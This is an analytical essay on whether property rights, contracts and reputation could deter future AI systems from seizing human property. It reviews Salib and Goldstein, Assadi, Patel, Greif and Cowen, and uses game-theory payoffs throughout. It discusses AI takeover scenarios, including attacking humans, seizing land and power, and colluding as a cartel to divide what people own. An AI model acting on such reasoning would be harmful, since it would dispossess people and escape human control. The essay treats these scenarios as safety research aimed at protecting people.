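Code enforces property rights best for things that exist only as entries on the ledger. A smart contract can exchange one token for another in a single step, so neither side has to trust the other to deliver. If one side owes a truckload of wheat, a person or sensor has to report to the contract whether the wheat arrived, and that report may be wrong or falsified.

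Code offers no comparable protection against cartels, and may even help them. In the earlier Cournot example, a seller gains 156 by cheating on a cartel. Suppose each of the two sellers first locks 160 in a smart contract that forfeits the money if the seller exceeds its quota. Cheating is then unprofitable, even if the sellers meet only once, provided the contract can observe how much each seller produces. Buyers would then pay the monopoly price because the sellers could rely more on each other's promises.

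Physical property is a larger problem. A ledger can list someone as the owner of land, but validators can't remove an AI system's machines from it. The same is true of power stations and computer chips. In Miller and Drexler's design, programs can't steal processor time from a machine's owner, but the software can't stop someone from carrying the machine away.

The ledger's rules also depend on the people who run its computers. In 2016, after a thief stole ether from a smart contract called The DAO, most of Ethereum's operators adopted new software that returned it to the investors. If rival AI systems ran most of the computers, they could agree on changes that benefited themselves. People who objected would be left with a separate version of the ledger, which the AI systems might refuse to recognize.

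Code also can't protect the person who holds a key. A thief who can't guess the key can extort it from its owner. Accounts that need signatures from several people in different places make this harder, and an owner who refuses to reveal a key can at least deny the thief the money. But tokens are useful only while someone will accept them in exchange for other things. If AI systems controlled the farms and power stations and stopped accepting people's tokens, people could keep all their tokens and still be unable to buy food.

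## Proposals to bring AI systems under property law

Software can't stop an AI system from seizing land or power stations, so several writers would rely on law instead. They want governments to let AI systems own property, sign contracts and sue. A system that owned property could lose it if ownership became insecure, so it might leave other owners alone and object when its rivals seized property. This is the strongest reply to the worry that rivals would take things instead of buying them, because even with no authority above them, each would hold back for fear of being the next victim.

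The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this proposal in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care much more about whether the locals respect property than about whether the locals share their values. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, people could live comfortably on what they owned. Later versions differ mainly in why robots would use the same law for themselves and for people.

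### Turning one conflict into many trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the fact that current law treats an AI system as its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from the owner's. A capable system that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee that have the same reason. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs:

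| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 when each could have had 3,000.

A right not to be deleted could give AI systems a reason not to rebel, but only if exploiting them yields enough for both sides. Suppose a one-sided attack by humans yields 5,000, and humans treat the systems well enough that the systems get 1,500 and humans keep 3,500. The systems prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. If the attack yielded only 3,999, humans could not give the systems 1,000 and still keep 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because it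 only moves value from one side to the other.

People and AI systems can't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a breach there might be no court left, or nobody left to sue. But they can sign small contracts, such as one in which a system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side earns 3 if both perform, but either could earn 5 by taking what the other delivers and giving nothing back. If a court makes the defaulter pay damages, defaulting earns only 2, so both perform. AI systems would also need property rights, since their owners could otherwise confiscate what they earned, and a right to sue for deliberate harm, since people could otherwise get better terms by threatening to destroy them.

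An attack happens once, but the two sides can keep trading. A side that earns 3 per trade has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than it would have gained from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that contract rights make peace more profitable than attack for both sides.

Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would only increase the number of trades needed. That is wrong if each trade yields the same amount. At a discount factor of d per round, earning 3 per round forever is worth 3/(1 − d), which reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. How demanding this requirement is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, it is equivalent to an annual discount factor of at least about 0.80, which many systems might meet. With one trade a month, the annual factor must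 be at least about 0.993.

The trading must also have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack before it, and therefore before the trade before that, and so on back to the first.

Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 in total, a side that sees more than about a 9 percent chance of being attacked does better to attack first. If trade is worth 10,000, that side can tolerate a chance of up to 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to demand them. People could profit by dominating weak systems, so granting them rights instead would be a credible sign that people meant to trade.

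They support the general idea with research by the economist Saumitra Jha, who found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both studies lived under working governments, which supplied the enforcement that rival AI powers might lack.

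Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the incentive disappears when people have nothing left to sell. In their account, whether that happens depends on which resource limits the AI systems. A system that is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in food and energy, since people don't need chips to live. A system that is short of energy would do the work itself, since people use energy too.

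AI systems that can earn money can use it to gain power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the systems' rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. They would also withhold any right to privacy or to make copies. These limits would work only while courts could still punish the systems, and Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights makes no difference once a system can defeat humanity at little risk.

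Their model treats all AI systems as a single player, so the protection comes entirely from what humans can sell and not from rivalry between the systems.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's version of the proposal, published in 2025 and last edited in January 2026, depends on rivalry among AI systems. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He doesn't assume that people can still do useful work. They could live entirely on rents and dividends, and they would be protected because AI systems would own property too and would worry that an attack on one group of owners might spread.

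Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. Affection for Alaskans is part of why they don't, but he thinks the main reason is that seizing everything in Alaska would destroy trust in property everywhere else. Owners in other states would wonder whether they were next and stop working and investing.

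The example is less reassuring because there is so little to gain. A trillion dollars is about $3,000 per American and less than 1 percent of the country's household wealth. People today own nearly everything that AI systems might want, so AI systems would have far more to gain by taking it. They would have less to gain if they gradually earned most of the world's wealth, as Assadi expects.

Assadi's evidence for what happens when property becomes insecure is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. In an interview, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The civil war caused some of this, but more importantly, the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who ran the factories and grew the grain. Robbing owners who do no work would reduce output only if it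 also frightened the people who do the work.

Assadi expects the argument to fail in three cases. If one AI quickly surpassed everyone else, it would have no other agents to frighten and no need for the existing economy. If AI systems could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't need property rights to settle who gets what. AI systems might also recognize property rights only for AI systems. Assadi thinks this last outcome is more likely if people deny AI systems rights, since rebelling slaves have sometimes massacred free people indiscriminately.

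Assadi worries most about the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. British settlers killed many of the Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century, and the colony sent survivors to a penal settlement, where most of them died. Assadi blames the huge technological gap, the lack of a shared legal system, and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. He thinks a gradual transition would avoid all three, because AI systems would spend years working in firms alongside people and accumulating property under human law. The third cause is doubtful, since a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, did persuade the main groups still fighting to stop at the end of 1831, though they lost their land anyway.

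Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, makes a similar case in the first post of a series on "Classical Liberal AGI". He argues that people start with nearly all the computing power, capital and factories, so an AI system that set up alone in the desert would grow more slowly than one that leased a car factory. Once AI systems had built their businesses under existing law, they might pay taxes to support people for the same reason that workers support pensioners. Patel estimates that about 20 percent of a six-figure American income goes to old people. Few workers would give that much voluntarily, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse.

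A commenter on the post objected that groups rarely keep political power after losing economic power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example. Governments have needed their citizens' work and taxes, but a government that drew its revenue from AI systems would have less reason to tax those systems on people's behalf. Patel's comparison holds only while someone can still make the taxpayers pay.

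### When respecting property pays

These proposals rest on a common condition. Suppose an AI system earns g in every period from an economy where owners feel secure. If it seizes some property, it gains K once, but its income falls to h in every later period because others trade with it less. At a discount factor of d, the system respects property if

d(g − h)/(1 − d) ≥ K.

The left side is the present value of the income the system would lose. With g = 10, h = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the system would lose 6 in every later period, which is worth 54 today. The system therefore leaves property alone unless it can gain more than 54 by seizing it.

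Salib and Goldstein take the lost income to come mostly from trade with the victim, while Assadi takes it to come from trade with others who are scared away. In Assadi's account, the condition can therefore hold even if the victim produces nothing.

Suppose people own land worth 100 to the system. If the system has an even chance of winning the land in a fight that costs it 10, its expected gain is 50 − 10 = 40.

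| Situation | Gain from seizing | Later income | Present value of losses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even fight, others alarmed | 40 | 4 | 54 | Respects property |
| Certain and costless win, others alarmed | 100 | 4 | 54 | Seizes |
| Even fight, others barely alarmed | 40 | 9 | 9 | Seizes |
| Certain and costless win, no need of others | 100 | 10 | 0 | Seizes |

If the system can win outright against people, the condition fails, even if other AI systems react as strongly as before. A system with a discount factor of at least 0.944 would be patient enough to meet the condition again and hold back from seizing the land. If the system could also defeat its rivals, or produce everything it used to buy from them, it would lose nothing by seizing the land, and no amount of patience would make it hold back.

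### Whether robbing people would alarm other AI systems

The third row of the table represents the objection in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, which compares stealing from people to taking eggs from a hen. The supplement adds that AI systems might inspect each other's code, or redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, and would then not need to treat a theft from humans as a clue to another system's honesty.

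Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing code might reveal little about their intentions. Two systems could jointly build an enforcer to police an agreement, but one might hide a back door in it. If such methods remain imperfect, AI systems would still have to predict each other's behavior from past conduct.

Even then, how much can be inferred from a system's theft from humans depends on how common such theft is. Suppose that one AI system in ten would rob other AI systems, and that all of these also rob people. If only a tenth of the remaining systems rob people, then seeing a system do so raises the chance that it would rob an AI from 10 percent to 53 percent. If nine-tenths of them rob people, the chance rises only to 11 percent. Either convention, respecting human property or ignoring it, can therefore sustain itself. An advantage of Assadi's and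 Patel's proposals is that systems that began under human law would start with the safer convention.

History suggests that owners can become comfortable with a convention that protects their own property but not that of another group. The United States seized land from Native Americans throughout the nineteenth century while settlers kept investing in farms and railways. Assadi argues that breaking treaties with the Cherokees was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then had less reason to negotiate and the wars that followed were costly. But those costs came from resistance by the tribes targeted next, while property rights among the settlers remained fairly secure.

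In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, Daniel Filan argued that AI systems could draw an obvious line between those that do useful work and those that don't, and rob only the latter. Assadi answered that newer systems would eventually make today's useful ones obsolete too, so a system that expected to live on its savings one day would not want a rule that allowed others to rob the useless.

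Filan suggested that AI systems might upgrade themselves and never become obsolete. Assadi replied that people might be able to upgrade themselves too, and that even systems that never became obsolete would depend on weaker ones, which might demand higher wages or go on strike after seeing people robbed. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves there, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi thought the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own hardware first. Like much of the exchange, this depends on guesses about future technology.

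They also disagreed about animals. Assadi said that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas people and AI systems can talk. A man who sells ice cream on a beach couldn't follow Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon doesn't rob him. But courts protect him, and Amazon's managers would go to prison if they stole his stock. Filan asked why, if everyone fears setting a bad example, people who worry about how future AI systems will treat them still eat pigs. Assadi answered that most people have never considered the connection and that animals don't respect such a norm, but he also said the argument might be a reason to become vegetarian again.

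The most serious problem that Filan raised is that thefts could spread. Suppose each AI system has a 0.5 percent chance of robbing people at some point, and one robbery makes the next more likely. The chance of a first robbery is about 39 percent with 100 independent systems and about 63 percent with 200. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police each other. Adding rivals would increase the number of systems that could do this, but it would also make a first theft more likely.

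He guessed that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction was roughly 5 to 10 percent if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a single AI rapidly becoming far stronger than everyone else, which property rights can't prevent.

### Traders who punish cheats without a court

People have sometimes enforced agreements without a state. The best-known example, which Salib and Goldstein also cite, is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who sent goods to agents in distant ports. An agent could easily embezzle the goods, and suing him was slow and uncertain. In a 1993 article, the economic historian Avner Greif used letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the merchants shared news about agents and all refused to hire any agent who had cheated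 one of them.

Suppose an agent can embezzle 30, working for a Maghribi merchant pays him 5 more per period than any other work, and his discount factor is 0.9. If only the cheated merchant dismisses him and he finds an equally good job after missing two periods, he loses about 9, so embezzling is worthwhile. If no merchant ever hires him again, he loses 45, so he stays honest. The group doesn't need to use force, because the agent wants future work from its members.

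Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie later disputed this account, arguing that the merchants relied on courts more than Greif claimed. If Greif is right, his account helps the case for order among rival AI systems but offers less to people outside the group. He reported that the Maghribis did not hire Italian Jewish traders as agents, even though they expected such dealings to be very profitable, and their system of punishment protected only members.

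### How the same network can enforce a cartel

In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to libertarians who wanted competing private firms to replace the police and courts. Customers would buy protection from an agency, and agencies would settle disputes between their customers by arbitration. Cowen objected that rival agencies able to cooperate in this way could also fix prices, divide up territory and impose taxes.

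Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* explains why the usual pressures on a cartel would fail to break up a cartel of protection agencies. A baker who leaves a bread cartel can undercut it without the other bakers' help, but a protection agency needs other agencies to honour its decisions. Suppose protection is worth 100 to a customer if the other agencies honour it, and 20 if they don't. The cartel charges 60, and a newcomer that the cartel refuses to deal with charges 10. The customer gains 40 from the cartel and only 10 from the newcomer, so the newcomer fails even at a sixth of the price. The cartel could also attack the newcomer with the force it uses against criminals.

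David Friedman, the economist whom Cowen was answering, thought outlaw agencies would go out of business even if nobody organized to punish them, because settling disputes by violence is expensive. He also expected there to be too many agencies for collusion to work. Cowen replied that an outlaw agency might attract customers by promising never to hand them over for trial. He also argued that many separate police forces already cooperate, so whether agencies can collude depends on how many independent authorities can make a final decision. He added that if there were too many agencies to collude, they would also be unable to cooperate in punishing renegades.

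In 1999, Cowen and Daniel Sutter extended this reasoning to voluntary cooperation more generally. They argued that if a group's members can resist leaving useful work to others, they can also resist breaking a harmful agreement.

Bryan Caplan initially replied that agencies would need only separate agreements with each other, not a network that could act as a cartel. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, then argued that Cowen had confused self-enforcing cooperation with cooperation that needs enforcement. Two agencies that agree on how to settle disputes both want to keep the agreement, since breaking it leads to costly fights, but if they agree to charge high prices, each wants to undercut the other. A network might therefore keep the peace without being able to fix prices. Caplan and Stringham support this with case studies of networks before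 and after antitrust law.

The distinction is sound, but a price cartel can also be self-enforcing when the same few parties deal with each other repeatedly, as in the Cournot example. A network that could also cut off or attack a cheater would make the cartel easier to sustain.

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Hanson (2000) agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers anyway and with Caplan that the network effects might be weak, but he still considered collusion a serious concern. As a compromise, he proposed allowing private law under antitrust regulation. That could work for law firms inside a country. Regulating AI systems stronger than any government would require an authority that could enforce rules on them, and the problem arises because no such authority exists.

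### A narrow range of cooperation

Rival AI systems could trade safely by, for example, inspecting each other's code, sharing records of past conduct or jointly building enforcers. All of these methods would also help the systems keep a cartel together or agree on how to divide what people own. Contracts enforced by code raise the same concern.

Assadi's proposal therefore works only if AI systems cooperate well enough to notice and punish thefts from people, but not so well that they can agree to share the proceeds. Nobody knows how to keep AI systems within this fairly narrow range, and their ability to cooperate would probably keep improving. Anderlini and colleagues' model avoids this difficulty only by placing one agent, a top predator that punishes thieves, above the rest.

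Caplan and Stringham's reply also holds better for some third parties than for others. A member of a price cartel cheats by offering customers a lower price. But suppose two AI systems agree to divide people's land, worth 100, equally between themselves. If one cheats by taking 60, the other gets 40, and the people who owned the land still get nothing.

They could try to break up the agreement by offering one system 60 to defend them against the other. That system would prefer 60 to its share of 50, and they would keep 40. But they would also need a way to stop their defender from taking the remaining 40 once its rival had backed down.
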